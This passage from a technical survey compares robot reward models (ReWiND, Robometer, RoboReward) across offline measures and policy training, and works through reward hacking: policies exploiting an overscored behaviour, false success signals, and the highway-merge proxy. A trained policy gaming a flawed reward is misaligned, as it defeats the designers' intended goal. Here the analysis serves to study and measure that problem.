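| Measure | Recordings it needs | Perfect result | Frame counter | Frame counter that checks the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | Successes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cycle-VOC | Successes, played forwards and backwards | 1 | 0 | 0 |
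| Confusion matrix, ten tasks | Successes at different tasks | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Kendall's tau | Better and worse attempts at one task | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| MAE | Attempts with correct scores | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Some tests measure how well a reward model identifies when an attempt went wrong. *ProcVLM* (2026) treats the first frame where predicted progress reaches its maximum as the start of the failure, and measures how far that frame is from the one a person marked, as a fraction of the video's length. A model that only counts frames always picks the last frame, so its error is about 0.5 for an attempt that went wrong halfway through.

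Liang and colleagues use correlation with time to detect failures. They compute it over a short moving window and flag a failure when it falls below −0.5, unless Robometer's separate success prediction overrides the flag. On 100 recordings of seven tasks, 70 of them failures, this method flagged 77% of the failures and left 70% of the successes unflagged, averaged over the tasks. It depends on the scores falling when something goes wrong, which VOC on clean demonstrations does not test.

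### The same gap in trained models

Zhang and colleagues compared ReWiND with several earlier reward models on 17 simulated tasks that were not in the training data. The three strongest earlier models placed in one order on successful videos and in the reverse order on rollout ranking.

| Model | Spearman correlation with time, successful videos | Rollout ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Video-Language Critic | 0.62 | −0.18 |
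| GVL | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| LIV, fine-tuned on the demonstrations | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| ReWiND | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Video-Language Critic's training objective rewards scoring later frames above earlier ones, which is nearly what VOC measures. But it ranked rollouts worse than chance. LIV scores single images, so it can't rely on frame count.

A change to ReWiND's design shows the effect of making frames easier to count. ReWiND normally receives a positional embedding, which marks an item's place in a sequence, for the first frame only, because Zhang and colleagues expected the network to "cheat" if every frame had one. When they added embeddings for the other frames, correlation with time on unseen demonstrations rose from 0.79 to 0.85, while rollout ranking fell from 0.82 to 0.71. The fall is modest, equivalent to four extra swaps between neighbouring groups over 17 tasks.

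A change in the training data had a much larger effect. ReWiND learns from about 356,000 public robot recordings from the Open X-Embodiment collection and 100 demonstrations from the simulator used for testing. Without those 100, the correlation on unseen demonstrations fell only from 0.79 to 0.77, but rollout ranking fell from 0.82 to 0.18, and the average difference in reward between neighbouring groups fell from 0.41 to 0.08. Checking only unseen demonstrations would therefore have made the simulator data seem unimportant.

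Liang and colleagues found a similar gap on RoboFAC, a dataset of 10,722 recordings, 9,440 of them failures. They compared Robometer with Qwen3-VL, the general-purpose vision-language model they had built it from.

| Model | VOC | Kendall's tau | Success score minus failure score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer, no training on RoboFAC | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.141 |
| Qwen3-VL, fine-tuned on RoboFAC | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.008 |
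| Robometer, fine-tuned on RoboFAC | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.302 |

Qwen3-VL fine-tuned on RoboFAC scores higher on VOC than the original Robometer, but it gives successes and failures almost the same final score, much as a model that only counted frames would. Fine-tuning on RoboFAC alone was apparently not enough for Qwen3-VL to learn the difference, whereas Robometer had already trained on a far larger collection. A shortage of failures cannot explain the similar scores, because RoboFAC consists mostly of failures.

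Rescaling can also make the measures disagree. *TOPReward* asks a vision-language model whether the robot has completed the task and uses the probability of the answer "true" as the score. It then rescales the scores within each video to run from 0 to 1. This does not affect VOC, but most videos then end near 1 regardless of what happened in them. Liang and colleagues therefore left out the rescaling when they compared attempts. Even without it, the method reached a Kendall's tau of only 0.13 on their recordings from new robots and scenes, with a VOC of 0.40.

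Two tests can rank the same reward models differently even when both include failures. On Lee and colleagues' benchmark, the larger version of RoboReward clearly beats the smaller one, with an MAE of 0.67 against 0.85. On Liang and colleagues' recordings, the smaller version ranks attempts slightly better, with a tau of 0.50 against 0.47.

### How training supplies the missing failures

The frame counter is also a perfect solution to part of the training problem. ReWiND's progress loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

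$$L_{\text{progress}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(R(o_{1:t}, z) - t/T\big)^2 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(o^{\text{other}}_{1:t}, z)^2$$

Here R is the reward model, z is the instruction and o₁:t is the video up to frame t. The frame counter makes the first sum zero. The second sum, over videos of other tasks, rules out the simple frame counter, but the frame counter that checks the task makes both sums zero. The loss does not train the model to recognize a failed attempt.

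Rewinding supplies the missing examples. Zhang and colleagues pick a random frame i, play the video forwards to that point, then play k frames backwards and discard the rest:

$$L_{\text{rewind}} = \sum_{t=1}^{i}\Big(R(o_{1:t}, z) - \frac{t}{T}\Big)^2 + \sum_{t=1}^{k}\Big(R([o_{1:i}, o_{i-1:i-t}], z) - \frac{i-t}{T}\Big)^2$$

If a 16-frame video turns back at frame 10 and rewinds for four frames, the labels rise to 10/16 and then fall through 9/16, 8/16 and 7/16 to 6/16. A model that only counts frames would continue up to 14/16, and the loss would penalise it more for each rewound frame. The model therefore has to use what the pictures show to predict the labels.

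During training, each video has an 80% chance of being rewound and, independently, a 20% chance of being paired with the wrong instruction. In a tenth of the rewound videos, only the last three frames play backwards, which imitates an attempt that almost succeeds. Zhang and colleagues chose these proportions in small early experiments and did little tuning.

Lee and colleagues object that rewinding takes no account of what the demonstration shows. Their alternative, counterfactual relabelling, keeps the video and changes the instruction:

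1. A vision-language model describes a successful video in detail.
2. A language model proposes other instructions under which the same video would count as a failure or a partial success.
3. A vision-language model checks each instruction and score against the five-point scale, and rejects those that do not fit.

If a video shows a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove, the new label "place pepper in the shelf" might earn partial credit because the robot did move the pepper, while "clean the pot on the stove" would earn none. Relabelling thus adds intermediate scores for mismatched videos, which ReWiND always scores zero. Lee and colleagues also cut successful videos short before the task is finished, keeping the original instruction. Both methods use videos of competent behaviour, so the botched attempts come from RoboArena, a collection of real policy evaluations with human progress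 scores, which supplies 7,337 of the 45,072 training examples.

Robometer learns from failed attempts through comparisons. Its network takes in two videos and an instruction, and predicts the probability p that the first video does the task better. The comparison loss is −log p if that is correct and −log(1 − p) if it is not. Training uses three kinds of pair:

- two attempts at the same task with different outcomes, such as a demonstration and a failure
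- videos of two different tasks, where only one matches the instruction
- a video and a rewound version of it

Liang and colleagues cut all the videos to eight frames, so that length gives no clue about quality.

The progress labels also needed correcting because people often keep recording after the robot has finished, so t/T can be well below 1 when the task is already done. Liang and colleagues watched ten videos from each source, estimated when the task usually ends, and labelled every later frame 1. For most sources, the task ended 80–95% of the way through the video. They used sources where the end point varied widely only for comparisons.

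A policy trained with Robometer receives Robometer's progress score as its reward. Real failed attempts have no progress labels, so comparisons with them affect the score only indirectly, through the parts of the network shared by the progress and comparison predictions. Rewound and mismatched videos do have progress labels, so they affect the score directly.

### What each kind of failure adds

Zhang and colleagues and Liang and colleagues each retrained their model with one component removed at a time. The teams used different recordings and formulas, so the numbers are comparable only within each model. The last column is the average difference between neighbouring groups for ReWiND, and between successes and failures for Robometer.

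| Model | Correlation with time | Rollout ranking | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| without rewinding | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| without reworded instructions | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| without public robot data | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Robometer | 0.945 | 0.643 | 0.320 |
| without rewinding | 0.860 | 0.480 | 0.150 |
| without pairs of different tasks | 0.930 | 0.560 | 0.260 |
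| without pairs of different quality | 0.915 | 0.585 | 0.235 |

Rewinding helped both models substantially, and it helped Robometer more than the pairs that include real failures did. Rewinding also improved the correlation with time, so ranking can improve without worsening the fit to demonstrations.

The gain from reworded instructions is less obvious, since they add no failures. ReWiND gets several extra wordings from a language model for each of its 20 simulated training tasks. Zhang and colleagues included them to make the scores less sensitive to phrasing, and tested this by giving one video four wordings of the same instruction. The scores' average correlation with time was 0.74 with the extra wordings in training and 0.52 without them.

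Liang and colleagues ran another experiment to separate the effect of comparisons from the effect of real failures. They trained models on 1,709 successful demonstrations from the LIBERO simulator, first with progress labels alone and then with comparisons as well. In a third version they added 1,929 failures, made by replaying demonstrations with random noise in every action. They repeated the experiment with their full training set and tested those models on recordings from new robots and scenes.

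| Training | LIBERO: VOC | LIBERO: tau | New scenes: VOC | New scenes: tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Comparisons added, no failures | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Comparisons and failures | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.64 |

In LIBERO, adding comparisons lowered VOC and improved ranking, so choosing a model by VOC would have meant choosing the worse ranker. In the new scenes, VOC stayed within 0.02 while tau doubled. (A breakdown by robot gives the model trained on progress labels an average VOC of 0.81 instead of 0.93, because it scored only 0.20 on one of the six sets of recordings.)

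Training on real failures raised tau by 0.18 in LIBERO and by 0.10 in the new scenes. The gain may have been larger in LIBERO because the test failures there came from the same noisy replays as the training failures. People collected the failures in the new scenes separately, so the smaller gain is probably a better guide to what an engineer could expect.

The way the network compares videos also affected the score. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the network scores each video separately and the loss compares the two scores, while Robometer processes both videos together. In the new scenes, the Bradley-Terry version reached a tau of 0.33 and Robometer reached 0.64. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to Robometer's ability to compare the two videos frame by frame.

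It is also unclear how similar the test failures in RoboReward are to the training failures. The table gives the smaller model's mean absolute error (MAE), so lower is better.

| Training data | Whole benchmark | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without clipped videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without clipped or relabelled videos | 1.450 | 0.797 |

When trained without either kind of artificial failure, the model did worse than the general-purpose model it started from, which had a mean absolute error of 1.032. Answering 3 every time would give an error of 1.2 if all five scores were equally common. Without the artificial failures, almost all the training videos outside RoboArena showed successes with the top score, so training did little to teach the model to recognize anything else.

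Adding artificial failures to the training data made practically no difference on RoboArena, where the failures are real. Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena's own training examples are enough for that kind of robot but do not prepare the model for other kinds. The results fit that explanation. People checked each failure in the rest of the benchmark, but these failures came from the same relabelling and clipping process as the artificial ones in the training data. So the experiment does not show how much artificial failures help with real failures on an unfamiliar robot.

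### Distances from the true reward

All these tests depend on which recordings the engineer happens to have. If the ground-truth reward is known, as it is in a simulator, the engineer can compare the two reward functions directly. The comparison should ignore potential shaping and positive scaling, since neither changes how policies rank. Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance of this kind called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first converts each reward R into a standard form:

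$$C_R(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The average is over a random action A and two random states, S and S′, from the same distribution. If someone adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, the extra terms cancel and the standard form stays the same. EPIC then takes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is

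$$D(R_1, R_2) = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

This distance is 0 for two rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, and 1 for a reward and its negative. The later STARC distances, from Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, also put rewards in a standard form, and a small STARC distance guarantees a small worst-case regret.

Reward distances such as EPIC are of little use for a reward model on a real robot, because there is no formula for the true reward to compare it with. EPIC also compares rewards for single transitions, whereas ReWiND and Robometer score each frame using all the frames before it.

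Even when the true reward is known, the error in a learned reward can be measured in more than one way. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) studied robots whose reward is a weighted sum of a few features, such as path length and jerkiness. One common measure, alignment, is the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weight vectors. Another is how much true reward the robot earns when it plans with the learned weights.

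In one example, the true weights are (0.5, 0.5), and two estimates, (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions. Both have an alignment of 0.98. On one navigation problem, the first estimate loses 0.08 of true reward and the second loses 0.52. When the goal is moved, the first loses 0.17 and the second loses nothing. Wilde and Alonso-Mora proved that alignment can be arbitrarily close to perfect while the loss of reward has no upper limit.

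They also ran simulations with random weights on three tasks: navigating near people, driving and serving drinks. The average Pearson correlation between alignment and the share of the best possible reward that the robot earned was only 0.41 to 0.45. Measuring the earned reward directly avoids this problem, but the result may not carry over to other environments. The average correlation between the reward earned in the training and test versions of a task was 0.44 for navigation, 0.48 for driving and 0.80 for serving drinks.

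## Do reward models that score better train better robot policies?

The most direct test of a reward model is to train a policy on it and count how often the policy succeeds. This takes a full training run for each reward model, and on a real robot somebody has to put the objects back after every attempt. Few studies have therefore measured both how several reward models score on recordings and how well they train policies. Most of the evidence comes from three teams testing reward models they had built themselves. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) tested versions of a reward model that another group had built.

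| Study | Setting | Reward models compared | Tasks | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Meta-World simulator | 3 | 8 | SAC |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two-armed robot | 2 | 5 | SAC |
| Lee and colleagues | Robomimic simulator | Checkpoints of one model, plus the model it started from | 3 | DSRL |
| Lee and colleagues | One-armed robot | 2 | 2 | DSRL |
| Liang and colleagues | LIBERO simulator | 3 | 2 | SAC |
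| Liang and colleagues | One-armed robot | 2 | 2 | DSRL |
| Thiruvenkadam and colleagues | One-armed robot | 5 | 3 | DSRL |

SAC (soft actor-critic) changes the weights of the policy network. DSRL starts with a policy that has already learned to turn random noise into movements. It keeps that policy fixed and trains a second network to choose the noise, so the robot mostly learns to pick the better movements among those it could already make.

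### Three reward models in Meta-World

Zhang and colleagues trained policies with their own reward model, ReWiND, and two others, Video-Language Critic and a version of LIV fine-tuned on the demonstrations. They pre-trained each policy on 100 demonstrations of 20 tasks, then trained it on eight new tasks for 100,000 steps, with three random seeds per task. They measured success by the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results. ReWiND reached 79%, which was 97.5% higher than Video-Language Critic at about 40%, and fine-tuned LIV scored lower still.

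| Reward model | Spearman correlation with time | Rollout ranking | Policy success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | 0.79 | 0.82 | 79% |
| Video-Language Critic | 0.62 | −0.18 | 40% |
| LIV, fine-tuned | 0.55 | 0.47 | Below 40% |

Zhang and colleagues say that the policy results match their analysis of the rewards. This is true of ReWiND, which came first on both measures. But Video-Language Critic ranked rollouts worse than chance and still trained better policies than LIV, which ranked them fairly well. Correlation with time put all three models in the same order as their policy results, but rollout ranking did not. With only three models, a measure unrelated to policy learning would match that order one time in six.

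The reversal may have happened because the reward models did not have to recognise success. Every method also received a bonus when an attempt succeeded, worth 200 in the simulator and 125 on the real robot, where a person judged success. ReWiND's score is at most 1 per step. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Zhang and colleagues used in pre-training, a perfect score at every step forever would add up to only 100. The bonus therefore made success worth more than any failure, which is much of what rollout ranking tests. It also removed the incentive to linger near the end of a task without finishing it. The reward model only had to guide the robot towards its first successes, and scores that rise along a successful path may do that even if they rank whole attempts badly.

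Policies that received only the bonus had a success rate near zero, lower than before they started practising. The scores made a real difference in the experiment, but only when combined with a reliable success signal.

The comparison also put Video-Language Critic at a disadvantage. Its developers designed it to train on thousands of demonstrations and on failed attempts, whereas Zhang and colleagues gave it 100 successful demonstrations. The comparison fairly tests which method works best with little data, but not how good Video-Language Critic can be.

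On the real robot, an hour of practice with ReWiND raised average success over five tasks from 12% to 68%, while practice with Video-Language Critic raised it from 8% to 10%. ReWiND also scored better on real videos, with a correlation with time of 0.91 compared with about 0.2 for Video-Language Critic. GVL had a correlation above 0.5 on the same videos, but Zhang and colleagues did not train a policy with it on the robot. They chose Video-Language Critic because it had been the best alternative in simulation. The robot experiment therefore shows that a very good reward model beats a very poor one, but not how well a middling one would have done.

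### Versions of one reward model

Lee and colleagues report the strongest correlation between reward model accuracy and policy success, 0.83. They trained a vision-language model to score attempts at three simulated tasks from 1 to 5 and saved checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different stages of training. They measured the mean absolute error of the original model and each checkpoint on attempts kept out of training, then used each one to train policies until the policies stopped improving. If the relationship is linear, accuracy accounts for about 69% of the variation in policy success.

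Lee and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy on held-out recordings is an effective guide to how well it will train policies. This is reasonable for deciding when to stop training a reward model, which is close to the comparison they made, but choosing between unrelated reward models is harder. Checkpoints from one training run share their data, design and type of label, and differ mainly in how much they have learned. Early checkpoints tend to be worse at everything, so almost any sensible measure of quality would rise along with policy success. Two unrelated models can have the same average error but very different effects on a policy, for example if one scores near misses too high and the other scores successes too low.

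Including the original model may also have raised the correlation, since it had no training on these tasks and was probably much less accurate than the later checkpoints. The numbers below are made up to show how much one such model can raise a correlation.

| Reward model | Mean absolute error | Policy success |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.6 | 20% |
| Checkpoint 1 | 0.8 | 80% |
| Checkpoint 2 | 0.7 | 90% |
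| Checkpoint 3 | 0.6 | 90% |
| Checkpoint 4 | 0.5 | 80% |

Accuracy and success have a correlation of 0.95 across all five models, but exactly zero across the four checkpoints alone. An engineer could use these errors to reject the original model but not to choose among the checkpoints.

The correlation also applies to only one type of label. In the same simulator, learned progress scores trained better policies than learned success labels over three seeds. Mean absolute error could not have predicted this, because an error of 0.5 on a five-level scale is not comparable to an error rate on success labels. Five progress levels worked about as well as a continuous scale, and Lee and colleagues chose five levels for RoboReward because people can assign them more consistently.

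Liang and colleagues ran a similar test with their three versions of Robometer trained on LIBERO data, which differed in whether their training included comparisons and failed attempts. They trained policies from scratch on two new tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave, with five seeds for each. They chose tasks where a plain success signal eventually leads to nearly 100% success, so the test compared learning speed. Policies learned fastest with the version trained on failed attempts, needing between a quarter and a half as much practice as with the success signal alone. That version also had the highest VOC and the highest Kendall's tau, so the result does not show which measure better predicts policy learning.

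*Robo-ValueRL* (2026) reports the same kind of agreement for variants of its own value model, which estimates how promising a situation is. The tests measured how consistently the estimates followed progress, how smoothly they changed, and how well they detected errors. The variant that used a short stretch of recent history did best overall and also produced the most successful policies on both tasks, inserting a chip and taking apart a block structure. This is further evidence that removing a useful part from a reward model tends to harm both its scores and the policies trained with it.

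### Unrelated reward models on real robots

Lee and colleagues also compared the larger version of RoboReward with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model for robotics. The model with the lower mean absolute error on their benchmark trained better policies on both tasks, measured over 20 attempts each.

| Reward model | Benchmark error | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
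| None (policy before training) | – | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, larger version | 0.67 | 50% | 80% |

The Gemini model made serious mistakes on these tasks, giving 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer shut and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it. But the model with the better benchmark average could easily have been the worse choice on another robot. RoboReward is more accurate on recordings from the type of arm used here, with an error of 0.77 against the Gemini model's 1.00. On a set of household tasks with a different arm, RoboReward's error is 1.20 and the Gemini model's is 0.30.

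Liang and colleagues compared Robometer with the smaller version of RoboReward by training a robot to move a bowl from a dish rack to the table. The starting policy, a general-purpose robot model called π₀, succeeded 20% of the time. After 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes, the policy trained with Robometer succeeded 85% of the time and the one trained with RoboReward 55%. With 20 attempts per policy, two equally good policies would differ by this much about 8% of the time. The gap was clearer on a two-stage task, in which the robot had to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on. Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%.

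In these experiments, the reward model also determined when an attempt had succeeded. The robot lost a point at every step until then, and the reward model's score, between 0 and 1, offset part of that loss. An attempt ended when Robometer's predicted probability of success rose above 0.6, or when RoboReward gave 5 out of 5. RoboReward often gave 5 out of 5 when the robot had picked up the wrong object. That ended the attempt early, stopped the losses and earned the highest reward available, so the policy learned to repeat the mistake. RoboReward reported 51 successes during training, but 45 were false. Robometer reported 18, all of them real.

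On the corn task, RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the corn landed near the pot. The robot then moved on to the lid, and the finished policy tended to drop the corn in various parts of the dish rack.

Rollout ranking gave little indication of such a large difference. Averaged over six sets of recordings, Robometer has a tau of 0.64 and the smaller RoboReward 0.50. The gap is smaller on the two sets from Franka arms, the type used in this experiment. The models tie at 0.63 on one set, and Robometer leads by 0.57 to 0.49 on the other. Tau does not measure how often a reward model signals success too early, the most important error here. RoboReward was also designed to score finished attempts, but Liang and colleagues ran it on unfinished ones.

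The policy trained with RoboReward improved from 20% to 55% on the bowl task even though nearly nine in ten of the successes RoboReward reported were false. A policy that starts out reasonably capable can improve under a poor reward. This result illustrates a warning in the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) that better policy performance does not by itself show that a reward measures progress faithfully.

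In another experiment, rollout ranking matched policy success better than VOC did. Liang and colleagues trained policies on fixed collections of good and failed recordings from a small SO-101 arm, with no further practice. Policies trained with Robometer succeeded 2.4 times as often as those from the best alternative, while RoboReward did about as well as a plain success signal. On test recordings from the same type of arm, RoboReward's VOC is slightly higher than Robometer's (0.93 against 0.92), but its tau is lower (0.70 against 0.87). The better ranker trained the better policies here, whereas the opposite happened with Video-Language Critic and LIV. Liang and colleagues attribute RoboReward's weaker result to its coarse five-level scores and its tendency to score poor attempts too highly.

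They also used the reward models to select training data. They cut 50 unlabelled recordings of a two-armed robot into 615 segments, had each model pick the 100 that best matched an instruction, and trained a policy to imitate them. On two tasks, policies trained on Robometer's selections succeeded 4.5 times as often as those trained on the best alternative's. The alternatives also found many segments of the right task, but more of theirs showed failed or clumsy attempts.

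### A test by another group

Thiruvenkadam and colleagues set out to learn which kind of failed attempt is most worth collecting for a reward model. They fine-tuned Robometer on failures from four sources:

- **Kinesthetic teaching:** a person moves the robot's arm through a failed attempt by hand, and the robot then replays it.
- **Policy rollouts:** the robot tries the task by itself.
- **Human video:** a person fails at the task on purpose, using their own hands.
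- **Simulation:** software alters a successful attempt in a digital copy of the scene.

This gave them five reward models, including the original Robometer. They used each one to train π₀ on three tasks: removing a lid from a pot, pouring from a cup, and stacking cups. The reward also included a person's judgement of success. They tested each policy 20 times, in random order and without knowing which reward model had trained it.

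To score the reward models, they recorded 250 attempts by two other robot policies and graded each one from 0 to 1, allowing partial credit. They then compared the reward models' scores with policy success across the 15 pairs of reward model and task. The models' accuracy at ranking the attempts had a correlation of 0.40 with policy success, and their ability to tell successes from failures had a correlation of 0.24. If there were no relationship, correlations at least this strong would appear by chance about 14% and 39% of the time, respectively.

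The tests did identify the worst reward. The original Robometer scored poorly on stacking cups, and training with it cut the success rate from 45% to 5%. It estimated about 50% progress before the robot had moved anything, because the scene contained cups that were already stacked. No other pair combined a poor offline score with a poor policy. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues conclude that offline scores can identify a broken reward but do not reliably rank good ones.

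The pouring task shows that a reward model can train a better policy without scoring a particular failed attempt more accurately. One failed attempt deserved a credit of 0.4, but the original Robometer's score climbed to 0.77 because the cup was moving as it would in a real pour. The version trained on simulated failures gave similar scores on that attempt, yet the policy it trained succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 35% for the policy trained with the original.

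### Can both correlations be right?

The correlation of 0.40 does not show that the 0.83 failed to replicate, because the two studies compared different ranges of reward models. The Robomimic comparison ranged from an untrained model to a fully trained one. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues mostly compared reward models they had already selected for scoring well. For policy rollouts, human video and simulation, they tried several amounts of data and kept the version that scored best on the 250 recordings. Some of the discarded versions were very poor. For example, Robometer fine-tuned on 20 policy rollouts per task scored worse than it had before fine-tuning. Training policies with the discarded versions too might have produced a much stronger correlation, as adding the original model does in the made-up table.

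The policy results are also noisy. Averaged over the three tasks, the four fine-tuned reward models led to success rates between 60% and 73%, against 40% for the original. With only 60 attempts behind each average, two equally good reward models could easily differ by 13 points. If the best fine-tuned model cannot be identified from the robot trials, no offline measure can be expected to predict their order. A second training run with the same reward might also produce a policy with a different success rate, and repeating the test attempts on the first policy does not measure that variation.

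With 15 pairs, a correlation of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.14 to 0.76, so the data are compatible with a fairly strong relationship or with none. The interval is probably too narrow, because its calculation assumes independent pairs, and these share five reward models and three tasks. The Robomimic figure has a similar weakness, since checkpoints from one training run are not independent either.

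Mixing tasks can also distort the correlation, because some tasks are easier for the robot whatever the reward, and some are easier for a reward model to score. If these are the same tasks, the correlation will overstate the link between reward quality and learning; if they are different tasks, it will understate it. A cleaner test would compare many reward models on one task, then repeat this on other tasks, but Thiruvenkadam and colleagues had only five reward models per task, which is too few.

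An offline test is also more likely to predict how well the policy performs if it measures the job the reward model will do in training. In the Johns Hopkins experiments, a person supplied the success labels, so training depended less on the reward model's ability to recognise success. That may be why success detection had the weaker correlation. When Liang and colleagues let the reward model end attempts by itself, false successes did serious damage.

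Among the models *RoboValue* covers, those that score well for following forward progress can still respond poorly when a task moves backwards, which is another reason not to rely on one number. *ViVa* (2026) similarly finds that a value model with a higher correlation with time is not necessarily better. It therefore also compares how the scores change at milestones and errors that people marked in recordings of shirt folding, box packing and paper sorting.

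Another limitation of the studies by reward-model developers is that each team chose the tasks, settings and competing models. The results so far suggest that this matters. RoboReward raised success by 45 and 70 percentage points in its developers' tests, but by 35 and 0 in tests by Robometer's developers, who used the smaller version. Robometer raised success by 65 points on its developers' bowl task and lowered it by 40 on the cup-stacking task at Johns Hopkins. Both of these Robometer experiments used DSRL to train π₀ on the same type of arm. Different tasks explain some of the variation, and the results are not evidence that any test was unfair. However, developers know how to use their own reward model well and are more likely to test it where it works.

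Offline scores measured on other people's recordings raise similar doubts. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that Robometer and VLAC, another general-purpose reward model, both became much less accurate when applied directly to the LIBERO and Meta-World simulators. Both needed fine-tuning on data from those simulators before the comparison. An engineer relying on published averages would have expected higher accuracy. Scores from a few dozen attempts at the engineer's own task, including failures by the policy about to be trained, might at least expose a problem like the one with the stacked cups.

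## Why can a reward that ranks test trajectories well still train a bad policy?

A test set contains previously recorded behaviour. Training then shifts the policy towards whatever behaviour the reward model scores highest. If the reward model badly overscores some rare behaviour, the test set may contain few or no examples of it, while the trained policy may do it almost all the time.

### One bad score in a thousand

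Suppose a robot can behave in a thousand ways, all equally common in the test trajectories. One of them has a true reward of 0, but the reward model gives it 1. The other 999 have true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and the model scores them all correctly.

By the usual tests, this is an excellent reward model. Its mean absolute error is 0.001. It correctly ranks 99.8% of the 499,500 pairs of behaviours, misranking only the 999 that include the overscored behaviour, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.996. An engineer who checked 100 recordings at random would have a 90% chance of missing the mistake.

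Yet a policy that maximises the learned reward always chooses the overscored behaviour, which has the lowest true reward. The table shows how training with the same update rule as in the drawer example leads to this policy. The last column gives the share of pairs of attempts from the current policy that the reward model ranks correctly, excluding pairs in which both attempts show the same behaviour.

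| Updates | Attempts showing the overscored behaviour | Average learned reward | Average true reward | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 99.8% |
| 5 | 3% | 0.37 | 0.33 | 94% |
| 10 | 43% | 0.66 | 0.23 | 40% |
| 15 | 93% | 0.96 | 0.03 | 4% |

The reward model is the same in every row. Its accuracy falls because the policy gives it different attempts to rank.

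The direction of the error matters too. If the model had instead scored the best behaviour too low by 1, its test error would still be 0.001, but the policy would learn the second-best behaviour and lose only about 0.0005.

### From test error to policy error

The same reasoning works for any reward model. Let D(x) be how often behaviour x occurs in the test data, μ(x) how often the policy produces it, and e(x) the learned reward minus the true one. The average error on the policy's own attempts is

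$$\sum_x \mu(x)\,e(x) \;=\; \sum_x D(x)\,\frac{\mu(x)}{D(x)}\,e(x)$$

The ratio μ(x)/D(x) is how many times more often the policy produces x than x appears in the data. If this ratio never exceeds K, the policy's average error is at most K times the mean absolute error on the test data. In the example, K is 1,000, so the bound is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, which equals the error on the final policy's attempts.

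Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a version that uses an average of the squared ratio instead of its maximum:

$$\Big|\mathbb{E}_\mu[e]\Big| \;\le\; \sqrt{1+\chi^2(\mu\,\|\,D)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_D[e^2]}$$

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. The first factor, which Tang and colleagues call the coverage coefficient, is √1000 in the example, or about 31.6. The second is the root-mean-square test error, which is √0.001, or about 0.032. Their product is again 1.

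An engineer can work on the second factor before training, but the first depends on a policy that does not exist yet. If the labels are comparisons, even the second factor is usually unknown, because comparisons do not reveal the true reward values. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) gives a related coefficient for this case, based on errors in the difference between two scores, so adding a constant to every score does not count as an error.

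The bound also requires that everything the policy does had some chance of appearing in the data. Otherwise, the ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

For language models, Tang and colleagues split the coverage coefficient into one factor for new prompts and another for new kinds of answer. For robots, the equivalents would be unfamiliar scenes and movements. The factors multiply, so if each is 10, the policy's average error could be 100 times the root-mean-square test error.

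These are worst cases. A policy can move far from the data and still do well if the reward model is accurate there. Good test scores often go with good training, and *Beyond Pixels* (2026) reports that reward models that scored better on recordings trained policies faster on Meta-World tasks. Some robot experiments also limit how far the policy can move from the data. DSRL, for example, uses only movements the starting policy could already make, which should keep the ratio down.

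A reward model's test scores also depend on which policies produced the test recordings. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues, for example, tested their reward models on attempts by the robot policies π₀.₅ and MolmoAct2, but used those reward models to train π₀. The test scores therefore could not reflect reward errors that occur only on π₀'s attempts.

### Correlation in hand-written rewards

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* examined this problem in hand-written rewards before researchers studied it systematically in learned ones. In five of its nine examples, policies trained on the flawed reward, or proxy, earned less true reward as they became more capable, for instance through a larger network.

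In one simulation, cars join a highway from a ramp. The true reward favours short commutes, and the proxy favours a high average speed. Policies with small networks learned to merge by slightly slowing the other traffic. Those with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, which raised the average speed by letting highway traffic flow faster but left the passengers on the ramp stuck.

A proxy reward can train a bad policy even when it is highly correlated with the true reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt recorded 30 attempts by each of two versions of a policy, one from the first 1% of training and one from the point where the proxy reward was highest. They then calculated the correlation between proxy and true reward across the attempts. It was lower for the trained policy but still high, even where the policy was hacking the proxy. Only the speed proxy at the junction had a negative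 correlation.

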